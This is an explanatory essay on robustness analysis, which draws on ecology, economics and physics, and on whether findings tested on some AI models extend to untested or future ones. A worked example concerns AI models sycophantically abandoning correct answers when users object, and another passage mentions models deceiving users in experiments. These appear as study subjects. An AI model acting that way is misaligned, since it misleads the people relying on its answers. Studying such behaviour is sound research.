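# Testing a finding across many AI models: robustness analysis as a substitute for universality

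## The problem: from the AI models we can test to those we cannot

Robustness analysis is the practice of checking whether a result holds across models that differ in their details. Ecologists and economists have long used it on their equations and simulations. In AI research, it means running the same test on many AI models (trained systems such as particular versions of Claude, Qwen or Llama) and asking what their agreement implies for a model outside the test. A finding here is a claim that AI models have some property or respond in some way to an intervention. Researchers need robustness analysis because findings usually rest on experiments with a handful of models, but people want to rely on them for other models, including the one they use, one that a company keeps in-house, or one that nobody has trained yet.

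Authors often acknowledge that their findings may not extend to models they didn't test. *CAMGen* (2026) presents a tool for writing the short messages that programmers attach to code changes. It reports tests on three language models and leaves open whether the gains carry over to others. Even those three may change, since vendors can alter a model's weights or default settings without renaming it. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), a review of work published up to mid-2025, notes that many studies used the early OpenAI models GPT-3.5 or Codex, and that their results may not transfer to newer models.

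*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) studies how language models change their opinions, mainly using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. It justifies this choice partly by arguing that the outputs of leading models are increasingly converging. To check this, it repeats the study for one topic and one framing on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Testing a second firm's model strengthens the evidence, but such a limited repeat gives little indication of how far the finding extends beyond these two models.

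### How AI models come to differ

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system by four ingredients: the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule. The architecture is the arrangement of simple operations that make up the function. The task is a numerical measure of how well the network does on the data, and the learning rule adjusts the parameters step by step to improve that measure.

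For large language models, a slightly different list is more useful. A developer chooses an architecture and a scale, meaning the number of parameters and the amount of data and computation. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages, books and code. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations, ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable solutions. The developer is also on the list, because one firm's models tend to share unpublished data, code and training recipes.

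A finding could depend on any of these. Suppose a model flatters its users. The habit might come from the pretraining text, in which case most models probably have it, or from one company's raters, who happened to reward flattery. A test on that company's models alone cannot distinguish these two causes.

### What a universality argument would supply

In parts of physics, a universality argument gives a theoretical reason why a behaviour does not depend on the details that differ between systems of a certain class. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) works through the standard example, fluids near their critical points, in detail.

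When water boils in a closed vessel, liquid and vapour sit side by side with different densities. Further heating brings the densities together, and at 647 K and 22.9 MPa the distinction vanishes. This is water's critical point. Carbon dioxide has its own at about 304 K and 7.2 MPa. The molecules have little in common, yet near the critical point the difference in density shrinks according to the same law in both:

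density difference ∝ ε^β

Here ε is the proportional distance from the critical temperature, and the exponent β is roughly 0.35 for both fluids. In 1945 the chemist E. A. Guggenheim divided the density and temperature of eight fluids by each fluid's critical values and plotted the results, which all fell on one curve. Magnets show the pattern too. *Critical‐point universality and fluids* (Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers, 1977) recounts how Pierre Curie noticed in 1895 that magnetisation curves for nickel looked much like density curves for carbon dioxide.

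A technique called the renormalization group explained this agreement among cases decades later. Physicists can model a magnet as a grid of tiny arrows, each pointing up or down. They group the arrows into blocks of nine, replace each block with one arrow that points the way the majority did, shrink the grid back to its old spacing, and repeat. Near the critical point the magnet has patches of aligned arrows at every size, so the grid looks much the same after each round, while details such as the exact strength of the forces between neighbouring atoms stop mattering. Systems that arrive at the same end point behave alike near the critical point and form a universality class. A system's class depends only on the number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of the ordered state.

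Physicists learn from this why molecular details are irrelevant and where the boundary of the class lies. A two-dimensional magnetic film is outside the class that contains the fluids, and its β is 1/8. Some philosophers think that pointing to the dimension and symmetry the systems share is enough to explain their common behavior. Batterman replies that we must also show why those shared features matter and the rest do not.

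With an argument like this for AI, a researcher could test one model and apply the result to every model in its class, including models nobody has built. Even Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, do not offer such an argument for behaviour. Their nearest case concerns the learning rate, the size of the steps taken in training. If developers scale a network in the right way, a learning rate tuned on a narrow network stays close to the best choice for a much wider one. Mathematics about infinitely wide networks predicts this, but does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

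Elsewhere, the theory explains much less. A network's error falls along a smooth power law as data, computation and size grow, but no framework reliably predicts the exponent in advance across realistic settings. Simon and colleagues assign a model's capabilities, personality and goals to model "psychology", the level of study farthest from their own. They also list as an open question in what sense differently trained models learn similar internal representations, and say that a precise account would give confidence in applying theory from one model to many others. So for most behavioural findings, nobody can yet derive which details are irrelevant or where the class ends.

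### Levins's proposal

Population biologists faced a similar problem in the 1960s. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) estimated that a faithful mathematical description of several interacting, evolving species might take a hundred simultaneous equations, with parameters that could each take a lifetime to measure. Biologists had to simplify their models, and then could not be sure whether a result came from the biology or from the simplifications.

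Levins's remedy was to study the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. If the models lead to similar results, the biologist has what Levins called a robust theorem, and "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". His example was the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve broad niches, which followed from a model with a few distinct habitats, one with a continuous range of environments, and one that represented the genetics explicitly.

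Levins also gave an example that fails. In the logistic equation for population growth,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

x is the population, r its intrinsic rate of increase and K the number the environment can support. If K fluctuates, a higher r leads to a smaller average population, because the population crashes faster whenever it exceeds K. Add a term −px for predation from outside, and the result can reverse: with K held steady, the population now settles at K(1 − p/r), which grows with r. One extra term was enough, and Levins called the theorem fragile.

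Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, define the method as varying aspects of a model and studying which of its implications stay the same. They add that the variation must be systematic. The researcher starts from one model and one result and deliberately changes the model. Finding two unrelated models that happen to share an output would not count.

### The pesticide that helps the pest

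The case that philosophers have examined most closely concerns predators and prey. The Lotka-Volterra equations describe the two populations:

dx/dt = rx − axy

dy/dt = bxy − my

The number of prey is x and the number of predators is y. Prey multiply at rate r when left alone, and a sets how fast predators kill them. Predators die at rate m, and b sets how fast they multiply by eating prey. The two populations rise and fall in endless cycles. Over a cycle, prey average m/b and predators average r/a, which are the levels at which neither population would change.

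Anything that harms both species, such as a general pesticide, raises m and lowers r. The average number of prey, m/b, then goes up, and the average number of predators, r/a, goes down. A farmer who sprays an insect pest may therefore end up with more of it if the spray also kills the pest's predator. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (Räz, 2017) describes how fishing led Vito Volterra to this result. Fishing in the Adriatic declined during the First World War, and the balance shifted towards predatory fish. It shifted back when fishing resumed.

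The equations are crude because they assume that prey without predators multiply forever and that predators never get full. In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg (2006) therefore let prey growth slow with crowding and let predators become satiated, and the Volterra principle still held. In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) went on to distinguish three types of robustness.

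Parameter robustness means a result holds when the numbers change, here r, a, b and m. Structural robustness means it holds when the equations change, for example to include crowding and satiation. Representational robustness means it holds under a different kind of description. Weisberg and Reisman tested this by replacing the equations with a simulation of individual animals that live and die partly by chance, and the principle appeared again. Houkes and colleagues observe that models built with different techniques can more credibly be called independent than variants of one set of equations, but that such successes are hard to find.

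Räz then supplied something close to a universality argument for part of this territory. Write the prey's growth rate per head as r·f(x) and the catch per predator as p(x):

dx/dt = r·x·f(x) − p(x)·y

dy/dt = p(x)·y − my

At equilibrium p(x) equals m, and the ratio of predators to prey, y/x, equals r·f(x)/m. Suppose that p rises with the number of prey and that f never does. A pesticide raises m, so p(x) has to rise, so x has to rise, so f(x) stays level or falls. Since r falls as well, the ratio must go down. Weisberg's equations are special cases of this one. (In the version with satiated predators the populations may keep cycling, and nobody has shown that their averages match the equilibrium, so there the result might mean less than it appears to.)

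The proof also shows that the principle fails if prey breed faster per head as their numbers grow and the effect is strong enough. Räz thinks this is realistic for small populations. Weisberg and Reisman had stated the principle too broadly, for any pair of species in which more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators, with no condition on prey growth. In all of Weisberg's equations, prey growth per head stayed level or fell as prey numbers rose, so agreement among them could not have revealed the mistake. In the same way, a finding tested on a dozen similar AI models may be stated too broadly without their agreement revealing it.

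### Representing a target and being an instance

Robustness analysis comes from ecology, and it uses the words "model" and "robustness" differently from machine learning. The models in Levins's article are simplified representations of some part of the world, whereas an AI model is a trained system. In machine learning, "robustness" usually means that a system keeps working when given hostile or corrupted inputs. In robustness analysis, a result is robust if it holds across models. For example, the finding that a certain trick fools language models would be very robust in this sense if the trick fooled all of them.

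An AI model is a different kind of thing from a scientific model such as the Lotka-Volterra equations, and this affects the whole method. The equations represent fish, and like every scientific model of this kind, they are false of their target in some respect. Philosophers still dispute whether agreement among such models confirms anything about the world. An AI model, by contrast, is itself an instance of the kind of thing under study. If a Llama model deceives its users in an experiment, then at least one AI model does so under those conditions, and researchers need no idealisation to establish this. They still don't know whether the tested models are enough like the target system, often a future model, to support a conclusion about it.

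This makes cross-model testing more like laboratory biology, where a researcher tests a drug on mice, rats and monkeys before drawing conclusions about people. In *Going Outside the Model*, Bycroft (2010) also draws on experimental science, and finds that it uses a fallible but workable form of robustness analysis that can confirm results. Bycroft doubts, however, that robustness analysis helps much with scientific models in a field such as fishery biology.

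The line between representations and instances is not perfectly sharp. Houkes and colleagues mention that synthetic biologists have built one design for an oscillating genetic circuit in several media. Each version is both a realisation of the design and a working system in its own right. Similarly, a researcher may train a small AI model to stand in for a large future one, much as physicists study fluids that trap sound to learn about black holes. The small model is both an AI model itself and a representation of the larger one, so the researcher faces the ecologist's worry about whether it resembles the target in the features that produce the finding.

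### The order of a cross-model study

Weisberg's version of robustness analysis has four steps: check whether several models share a result, look for the common structure responsible for it, interpret that structure in terms of the world, and find out how sensitive the result is to small changes. With AI models, researchers also have to choose which real systems to study and then reason from those to another system. They may return to an earlier step, for example to narrow the claim after finding a single model that breaks the pattern.

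1. State the finding precisely and name the target system.
2. Decide which features to vary, beginning with those most likely to change the result.
3. Assemble the ensemble, the set of models on which to test the finding, and record which models were out of reach.
4. Run the same test on every model.
5. Estimate how much independent information the ensemble carries, since models with common data or weights partly repeat one another.
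6. Pool the results, giving a range for the next new model as well as an average.
7. Look for the shared core, the features common to the whole ensemble that might produce the finding, and intervene on them to see whether they do.
8. Compare the target system with the ensemble and decide whether the conclusion stays within the range tested or reaches past it.

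## Why agreement could count as evidence, and the objections

Scientists used agreement among experiments as evidence long before philosophers argued about agreement among models. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin drew on thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The results agreed, which Perrin took as evidence that atoms exist. Comparing methods can also expose a mistake. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed a bag-shaped membrane, called the mesosome, but only when the samples were prepared in certain ways. Biologists concluded that the preparation had created it. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, counts both cases as robustness analysis and asks how methods must differ for their agreement to count as evidence.

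The philosopher William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that the methods used to test a finding should be independent. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) explain in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* that it would be a remarkable coincidence if separate routes led to the same conclusion and nothing real corresponded to it. Wimsatt's calculation assumes that each of n methods has a probability p of giving a wrong result, and that one method's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Their common result is wrong only if all n methods have failed, which has probability p^n. With p = 0.3, five methods fail together about twice in a thousand times. By contrast, a chain of reasoning becomes less reliable with each added step. An argument with five steps, each 90% reliable, holds only 59% of the time.

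The calculation holds only if the methods fail independently. If all five have the same fault, they fail together 30% of the time, as often as one method would. Wimsatt warned of what he called illusory robustness, which arises when scientists presume independence on weak evidence.

The independence condition is hard for scientific models to meet. In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober pointed out that Levins had asked for models that share a biological assumption, so the models could not be independent. Rival models of one phenomenon cannot be logically independent either. For example, one model may assume that animals mate at random and another that they mate with animals like themselves. If the first model is true, the second must be false.

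### Confirmation without observation

Orzack and Sober's more basic objection was that comparing models involves no new observations, so it is hard to see how it could teach anyone anything about the world. Agreement might only reflect "something common among the frameworks". Houkes and colleagues illustrate the problem with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people on a checkerboard move house if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. One extension lets them look further than the adjacent squares. If some result holds however far they look, we can conclude that it holds in a real city only if we have reason to think that one of these models is right about that city. If all of them are unrealistic in some way that matters, their agreement doesn't help. Checking every conceivable model would remove this risk, but nobody can do that.

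Weisberg developed a new account of robustness analysis to answer this criticism. On this account, the method produces a robust theorem, a conditional claim of the form "other things being equal, if this structure is present, this result will follow". Agreement among models helps to identify the theorem, but "low-level confirmation" allows it to apply to the world. Low-level confirmation is evidence that a certain kind of mathematics can adequately represent the kind of phenomena being studied. For example, ecologists who already have reason to describe populations with coupled differential equations can use that reason to support what the equations imply.

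Houkes and Vaesen (2012), in *Robust!*, think that robustness analysis can establish less than it seems to, because a researcher has to choose a family of models before comparing its members. For example, the family might consist of models in which weights on springs slide over a surface without friction. The researcher may find that all of them share some behaviour, whatever the stiffness of the springs, and trace it to a common structure. But if there was little reason to trust frictionless models at the start, there is no more reason afterwards. The comparison can favour some members of the family over others, but it can't make the family as a whole more credible.

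In climate science, Elisabeth Lloyd pointed to fourteen models that all include rising greenhouse gases as a key cause of warming, and argued that their agreement supports the same causal claim about the real climate. James Justus (2012) tried to state this argument in terms of probability and found it incoherent for two reasons. First, a climate model entails its core assumptions because it contains them, but that doesn't confirm them. Second, two different climate models are incompatible descriptions of one planet, so we can't suppose that both are true and ask how probable their shared assumptions would then be.

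Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, suggests fixing the argument by treating the models' results, rather than the models themselves, as the evidence. Two incompatible models can produce the same result without contradiction. But whether that result supports their common core then depends on whether it matches observations of the climate, so data are still needed.

### Whether agreement would otherwise be a coincidence

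Kuorikoski and colleagues applied Wimsatt's argument to economic theory. In physics, a modeller can in principle use a fundamental theory to work out how much distortion each simplification introduces. Economists have no such theory, so they need another way to find out which simplifications matter. AI researchers have no such theory either, and they lack a universality argument for most of their findings.

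They sort a model's assumptions into three kinds. Substantial assumptions describe the causal mechanism that interests the economist. Galilean assumptions set aside other influences that might disturb it. Tractability assumptions serve only to make the mathematics solvable, and a result that depends on one of these is an artefact. So economists should replace the tractability assumptions, keep the mechanism, and see whether the result remains.

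Their example is a well-known family of models in which economic activity clusters in one place when economies of scale are high, firms have strong market power and transport is cheap. Each model needs a formula for transport costs. One formula makes the cost proportional to distance. In another, part of the goods is lost on the journey, like ice melting from an iceberg. Activity clusters under both formulas, which suggests that the clustering comes from the mechanism rather than the details of either formula.

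Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova (2011) objected that some false assumptions always remain after robustness analysis. For example, a model of how forests change over time assumed that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one. The modeller showed that the results didn't depend on this assumption, but left other false ones in place. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also doubted that the models are independent, since modellers take their alternatives from a standard toolbox and may select those that preserve the result. In their view, robustness analysis helps scientists discover hypotheses but doesn't confirm them.

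In reply, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, concede that comparing models isn't empirical confirmation, and that it helps only if the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic. But they reject the demand to remove every false assumption, because no model could meet it. On independence, they grant that two assumptions from one person's toolbox are weak evidence. They put more hope in the wider community, where rivals have an incentive to show that a result is fragile. They admit that they don't know whether this outweighs the bias towards similar models, and they partly share the worry that a whole field may work within one framework.

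Harris objects that scientific models are not measuring instruments, so an argument that works for instruments does not automatically work for models. This objection would stand even if modellers had a large toolbox and no bias. Suppose a person steps on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers and each shows 300 pounds. The readings agree because the person's weight acts on every scale. If the weight were something else, several unrelated faults would have to produce the same wrong number. But when several economic models predict clustering, real clustering didn't cause their equations to give that answer. Even if the prediction is true, it remains puzzling that models with different false assumptions all arrived at it, unless we have some further reason to think that each represents the economy well enough.

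The same difference undermines the independence condition that Kuorikoski and colleagues proposed. They say that once we know whether a result is true in the world, learning that one model yields it should not change our expectations about the next model. Scales can satisfy this condition. If I know that I weigh 300 pounds, a correct reading on one scale doesn't change what I expect from another. But if I know that industries cluster without knowing why, and then learn that a model with a certain mechanism yields clustering, I will expect clustering from a second model with the same mechanism. The method requires this shared mechanism, which is enough to break independence.

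*Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to Harris, accepts this point but distinguishes gaining confidence from having high confidence. When a result remains after economists replace one assumption, they learn that the result didn't need that assumption. They can then focus their doubts on whatever the models still share, including the mechanism, which is a real gain even though the models aren't independent. High confidence requires much more, because every assumption in the family has to be either true or demonstrably irrelevant. For instance, both transport formulas make costs rise with distance, so comparing them cannot show whether clustering depends on that assumption.

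This seems right, but showing that a result doesn't need a particular formula doesn't show that the mechanism produced it. Each formula might contribute to clustering in its own way. That is a real possibility with two models but hard to believe with ten quite different ones, so the number of models does matter, as long as their peculiarities are unrelated.

*Idealizations and Partitions* (Fuller and Schulz, 2021) offers a way to deal with several false assumptions at once when they cover every possibility between them. If a result held whether costs rose in proportion to distance, faster than distance or more slowly, an economist wouldn't need to know which was true. This works only when someone can say what all the possibilities are.

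### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach drops the independence requirement and starts from an experimental case. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of the plant *Clarkia pulchella* jittering in water. He checked that currents and evaporation were not responsible. He then found that pollen from other plants moved too, so the unusual shape of these grains was not the cause. The motion might still have come from a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter, but when Brown ground up minerals, the powder moved in the same way. Over the following decades physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. In 1905 Einstein explained the motion by the agitation of the liquid's molecules, and Perrin later used the record of experiments to argue that no other explanation could account for it.

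These experiments were far from independent. Many differed in only one respect, and a fault in how Brown suspended the particles could have affected them all. They were useful because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. Schupbach argues that this is the kind of diversity that matters. A new test adds support for a hypothesis when the hypothesis leads us to expect the result and some rival not yet ruled out leads us to expect its absence.

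Schupbach also works out how much support a test adds. Let H be the favoured hypothesis, H′ a rival that cannot be true along with it, and O every other possibility. E stands for the earlier detections and R for the new one. If H makes R nearly certain and H′ makes it nearly impossible, then

P(H | E and R) / P(H | E) ≈ [P(H)P(E|H) + P(H′)P(E|H′) + P(O)P(E|O)] / [P(H)P(E|H) + P(O)P(E and R|O)]

The top line exceeds the bottom line by at least P(H′)P(E|H′), which is the rival's initial plausibility multiplied by how well it predicted the earlier results. Eliminating a strong rival can therefore add much more support than eliminating a far-fetched one. Schupbach extends the argument to rivals that could both be true, such as molecular agitation and a vital force. In these cases, the evidence stops supporting one once we accept the other.

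*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) accepts this account for Brownian motion but doubts that it covers many comparisons of scientific models. Suppose several epidemiological models all predict that an intervention will eradicate a disease. The intervention's success in the world can't by itself explain their predictions. We have to add that the models are adequate for this question, and not by luck. That addition is a problem when the models make incompatible assumptions, as climate models do about how clouds form.

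Harris explains the problem with two rooms of possible witnesses to a murder. In Room A, at most one person saw it, so if two people name the same suspect, it cannot be because they both saw the crime. In Room B, either everybody saw it or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer, so the answers after the first add no evidence. According to Harris, a modeller who thinks that only one of two incompatible models could be adequate is in the Room A situation, and one who thinks that the models' differences are irrelevant is in the Room B situation. Neither modeller can find both a favoured explanation and a rival that the next model could be used to test.

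Agreement in Room A can still be evidence if the investigator has no reason to suspect collusion and knows that one of the people there is a witness. As more people name the same suspect, the witness is more likely to be one of them. Schupbach's account leaves out this kind of support, which comes from covering more of the possibilities and doesn't require an explanation of why everyone agrees.

### Which objections apply to AI models

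An AI model is itself an instance of what researchers study, so a test on it is an experiment, and the charge of non-empirical confirmation no longer applies. Justus's difficulty also disappears. Two climate models are competing descriptions of one planet, but a Llama model and a Qwen model aren't descriptions in this sense, so they cannot contradict each other. For the same reason, there is no counterpart to Room A. Any number of AI models can show a behaviour at once, and it can have the same cause in all of them.

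In an experiment on AI models, the bathroom scale now stands for the test, and the people who step onto it stand for the models. If five people in turn get a reading of 300 pounds, the scale may be stuck. A faulty test can likewise produce the same result for every model, and adding models won't reveal the fault. If the scale works, we know what these five people weigh, but it is still hard to infer what a sixth weighs, especially if the five belong to one family and the sixth is a stranger.

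So the question becomes one of inductive generalisation rather than truth. In Schelling's case, the researcher needed a reason to think that one of the models was right about the city, whereas a researcher studying AI models needs a reason to think that the ensemble resembles the target system in whatever produces the finding. Houkes and Vaesen's warning applies almost unchanged, because agreement within an ensemble cannot show that the ensemble was suitable. Researchers can rarely cover every possibility, since nobody can list all the ways in which future models may differ from present ones.

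The objection about independence also remains. AI models that learned from the same data can resemble the people in Room B, where the first answer determines all the others. Developers share architectures, text collections and training recipes, which closely parallel Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's standard toolbox. As with the predator-prey equations, agreement cannot show that a finding depends on something all the models share.

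Astronomers faced a similar limit with the first image of a black hole. In 2017 the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration combined eight radio telescopes into a virtual instrument about as wide as the Earth, and nobody had a second one to check the result. Doboszewski and Elder (2024), in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, argue that the 2019 image is nonetheless reliable because it held up across different methods of analysing the data. They contrast this with further observations by the same team using the same instrument, which would mostly repeat what the team had already done. A researcher who tests five versions of one AI model is much like a team repeating its observations. Agreement among the versions can show that the first result wasn't a fluke, but it can't rule out that something they all share produced it.

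Schupbach's account suits AI models better than it suits scientific models. AI models are real systems, so the hypothesis that a shared core produces a finding can explain why the tested models behave as they do. Researchers can look for rival explanations and choose models that would behave differently if one of them were true.

Part of Harris's criticism still matters, however. The prediction that the next model will behave the same way does not explain the behaviour of the models already tested, so their agreement supports the prediction only indirectly. The researcher has to support the shared-core hypothesis first, and then argue separately that the target system has the core.

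Harris mentions Ryan O'Loughlin's practical objection that climate models differ in too many respects at once for scientists to use them to eliminate rivals one by one. AI models from different developers also differ in many ways. This is mainly a problem when their results disagree, because the researcher can't tell which difference was responsible. Having many differences helps when the results agree, since the finding has appeared despite all of them.

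### A worked example

Suppose an AI model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. A researcher considers three explanations. The behaviour may come from a shared core, in this case training on people's ratings of answers, which the target system will also undergo. It may be a quirk that arises in some models for unrelated reasons. Or it may come from data that several developers used, such as a collection of example conversations in which the assistant backs down.

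Before any tests, the researcher gives these explanations probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If the shared core is responsible, every model with that core will show the behaviour. If the behaviour is a quirk, each model has a 0.3 chance of showing it, independently of the others. If shared data are responsible, every model trained on those data will show it. The researcher then tests five models that have both the core and the data, and all five back down.

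Bayes' theorem tells the researcher to multiply each starting probability by the chance that the explanation gave to the results, and to divide by the total:

- shared core: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3
- quirk: 0.5 × 0.3^5 ≈ 0.0012
- shared data: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

The total is about 0.5012, so the probability of the shared core is 0.3 / 0.5012, or about 0.60. The agreement has nearly ruled out the quirk, as Wimsatt's reasoning implies it should. It has not made the shared-data explanation any less likely relative to the shared core, because both predicted every result equally well. Testing more models of the same sort could reduce the quirk's probability toward zero, but the probability of the core would still not exceed 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.60.

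The researcher now finds a sixth model that has the core but learned from different conversations. If shared data were the cause, this model would have only a 0.3 chance of backing down, for some other reason. The model does back down, so the weight of the shared-data explanation falls from 0.2 to 0.06, and the probability that the core is the cause rises to about 0.83.

| Models that showed the behaviour | Shared core | Quirk | Shared data |
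|---|---|---|---|
| None tested yet | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| One | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Two with the same data | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Five with the same data | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Five with the same data, one with different data | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| One, and one with different data | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The last row may be the most useful for planning a study. With two models that differ in the right respect, the core has a probability of 0.74, which is higher than it could reach with any number of models that share the same data. Schupbach's formula explains this, because after five similar models, ruling out the quirk would remove a weight of only about 0.001, while ruling out the shared data would remove 0.2. The next test should therefore target the data.

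These figures depend on the researcher's judgements, some of which are hard to make. If the "different" conversations overlapped heavily with the old ones, the sixth model might have had a 0.9 chance of backing down under the shared-data explanation, and its agreement would have raised the core's probability only to 0.62. If the researcher had started with probabilities of 0.05 for shared data and 0.65 for a quirk, testing only similar models could have raised the core's probability to nearly 0.86. The example also leaves out explanations that nobody has thought of, and a faulty test that makes every model appear to back down would produce all six results.

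A model that refused to back down would have been more decisive evidence than agreement. The example assumes that, if the shared core explains the behavior, every model with the core has a probability of 1 of backing down, so one clear exception among those models would have refuted the explanation. In practice, a researcher would set this probability slightly below 1 to allow for noise in the test, and would treat an exception as strong evidence against the explanation.

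If the target system certainly has the core and learned from different data, the probability that it will back down is slightly higher than 0.83, about 0.88, because it might also back down for some other reason. But if the researcher is only 70% sure that the developer will still train on people's ratings, and thinks that a model without such training would have a 0.3 chance of backing down, the probability drops to about 0.71. Testing more of today's models would do little to reverse this drop, which comes from uncertainty about how the developer will train the target.

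## Stating the claim and choosing what to vary

A cross-model study needs a sentence that states what should hold and for which models. In Weisberg's procedure, modellers reach this sentence late, once they have a shared result and the structure behind it. Researchers who test AI models should write a draft before the first test, because the draft tells them which models are worth testing. If they write the claim afterwards, they can easily trim it to fit whichever models happened to agree. Adapted to AI models, the procedure becomes four instructions:

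1. Name the result, R, as something a second researcher could measure in the same way. "AI models are sycophantic" is too vague. "After a user objects, the model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one" is something we can count.
2. Name the shared core, C, as something a researcher could look for in a model outside the ensemble. "Training on people's ratings of answers" qualifies, but "being a modern assistant" does not.
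3. Write the conditional claim: AI models trained in way C show R, other things equal.
4. List what would defeat the claim, meaning the conditions under which a model could have the core and still not show the result.

The result should include the wording of the test and the exact versions of the models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that small changes in a prompt can alter a model's behaviour so much that researchers often have to limit a causal claim to one exact wording. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions.

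Naming the core takes judgement. Weisberg notes that modellers can sometimes prove that the same mathematical structure produces the result in every model, but otherwise have to decide which structures are similar enough. AI researchers nearly always have to make that decision. For example, two developers may both train on people's ratings, but one may pay experts to check facts while the other asks users which answer they like better. The researcher should decide whether both developers' models count as having the core before seeing how they behave.

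Weisberg hoped that modellers could eventually replace "other things equal" with a specific list of conditions under which a claim fails. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes rewarded answers more likely, provides an example. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers.

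*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect and identified two conditions for it. The model must already be likely to answer correctly, so that random rewards mostly reinforce good answers. The training must also use a narrow range of prompts, such as mathematics problems alone. With a broad mix of prompts, random rewards reinforce all sorts of behaviour and make the model worse. A careful version of the claim would therefore say that the effect fails if the model is weak at the task or the mix of prompts is broad.

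### How strong a claim to make

"Random rewards can improve a model" and "random rewards improve models" sound alike but need very different evidence, so it helps to distinguish five grades of claim.

| Grade | What it says about models trained in way C | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It can occur | At least one of them shows R | A fault in the original demonstration |
| It usually occurs | Most of them, in a named population, show R | A fair sample in which half or fewer show R |
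| It has a given direction | C never pushes the result the other way | One clear reversal |
| It has a given size | The effect falls within a stated range | Effects clearly outside the range |
| It has the same internal cause | One mechanism produces R in all of them | A model that still shows R after researchers disable the mechanism |

One ensemble can support a weak version of a claim and refute a stronger one. Shao and colleagues trained ten models with the same set of rewards, including random ones and ones that favoured wrong answers. A single Qwen model was enough to show that such spurious rewards can raise a mathematics score. But six of the ten were Llama models from Meta or OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, and spurious rewards almost never helped them. The claim that the effect usually occurs is therefore false for this ensemble. It would have looked well supported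 if the team had tested only the four Qwen models, so a claim containing "usually" has to specify which population of models it covers.

The claim about direction also fails across the ten models, since some Llama and OLMo models got worse. The size of the change varies too, even for a single model. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 but 10.2 on the 2024 edition of AIME, a harder competition.

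Shao and colleagues attribute Qwen's gains from wrong rewards to the model's tendency to write its reasoning as Python code without running it, which it did in 65% of answers before training and over 90% afterwards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) instead traces the gains to test questions that the models had memorised. Both causes may contribute, and test scores alone cannot show how much each does.

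The grades are not strictly ordered. An effect can have the same cause in every model and still vary in size, or it can be absent from most models and never reverse. Two results from the same study may also deserve different grades. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies the effects of training a language model on artificial data before ordinary text. In three pairs of runs that differed only in their random seed, the main benefit kept its direction and approximate size. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so even a claim about its direction would have been too strong.

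The direction of an effect often carries over to other models better than its size does. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained small models on different text collections to predict which collection would produce the better large model. Ranking the collections by the performance of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two collections for models with a billion parameters about 80% of the time. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined attempts to predict scores rather than rankings, and found that the expected linear trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases. The two percentages measure different things, but together they suggest that researchers should be more cautious about claiming the size of an effect than its direction.

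A stronger grade can also require more access to the models. According to Michaelov and colleagues, a closed model is enough to prove that an effect exists, but a claim about internal mechanisms requires at least the model's weights and sometimes its training data.

### Matching each comparison to a rival explanation

On Schupbach's account, a new test is useful when it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier tests could not. Researchers should therefore list the rival explanations first, then look for models that can be used to distinguish between them. If a rival attributes the finding to a particular feature of the models, the ideal comparison is between models that differ only in that feature. If the finding appears both with and without the feature, that rival loses most of its support.

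| Rival explanation | Comparison that would test it | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pretraining data | Models that learned from different text, or one design trained with and without the suspect text | Different developers' collections may overlap |
| Transformer architecture | A transformer and another design, with the same data and recipe | A hybrid design still contains some of the transformer's parts |
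| Scale | Several sizes from one family | Larger models usually train on more text as well |
| Post-training recipe | One pretrained model after several kinds of post-training, and after none | A recipe has many stages, which may need separate tests |
| One developer's habits | Models from several developers | One developer may build on another's weights |
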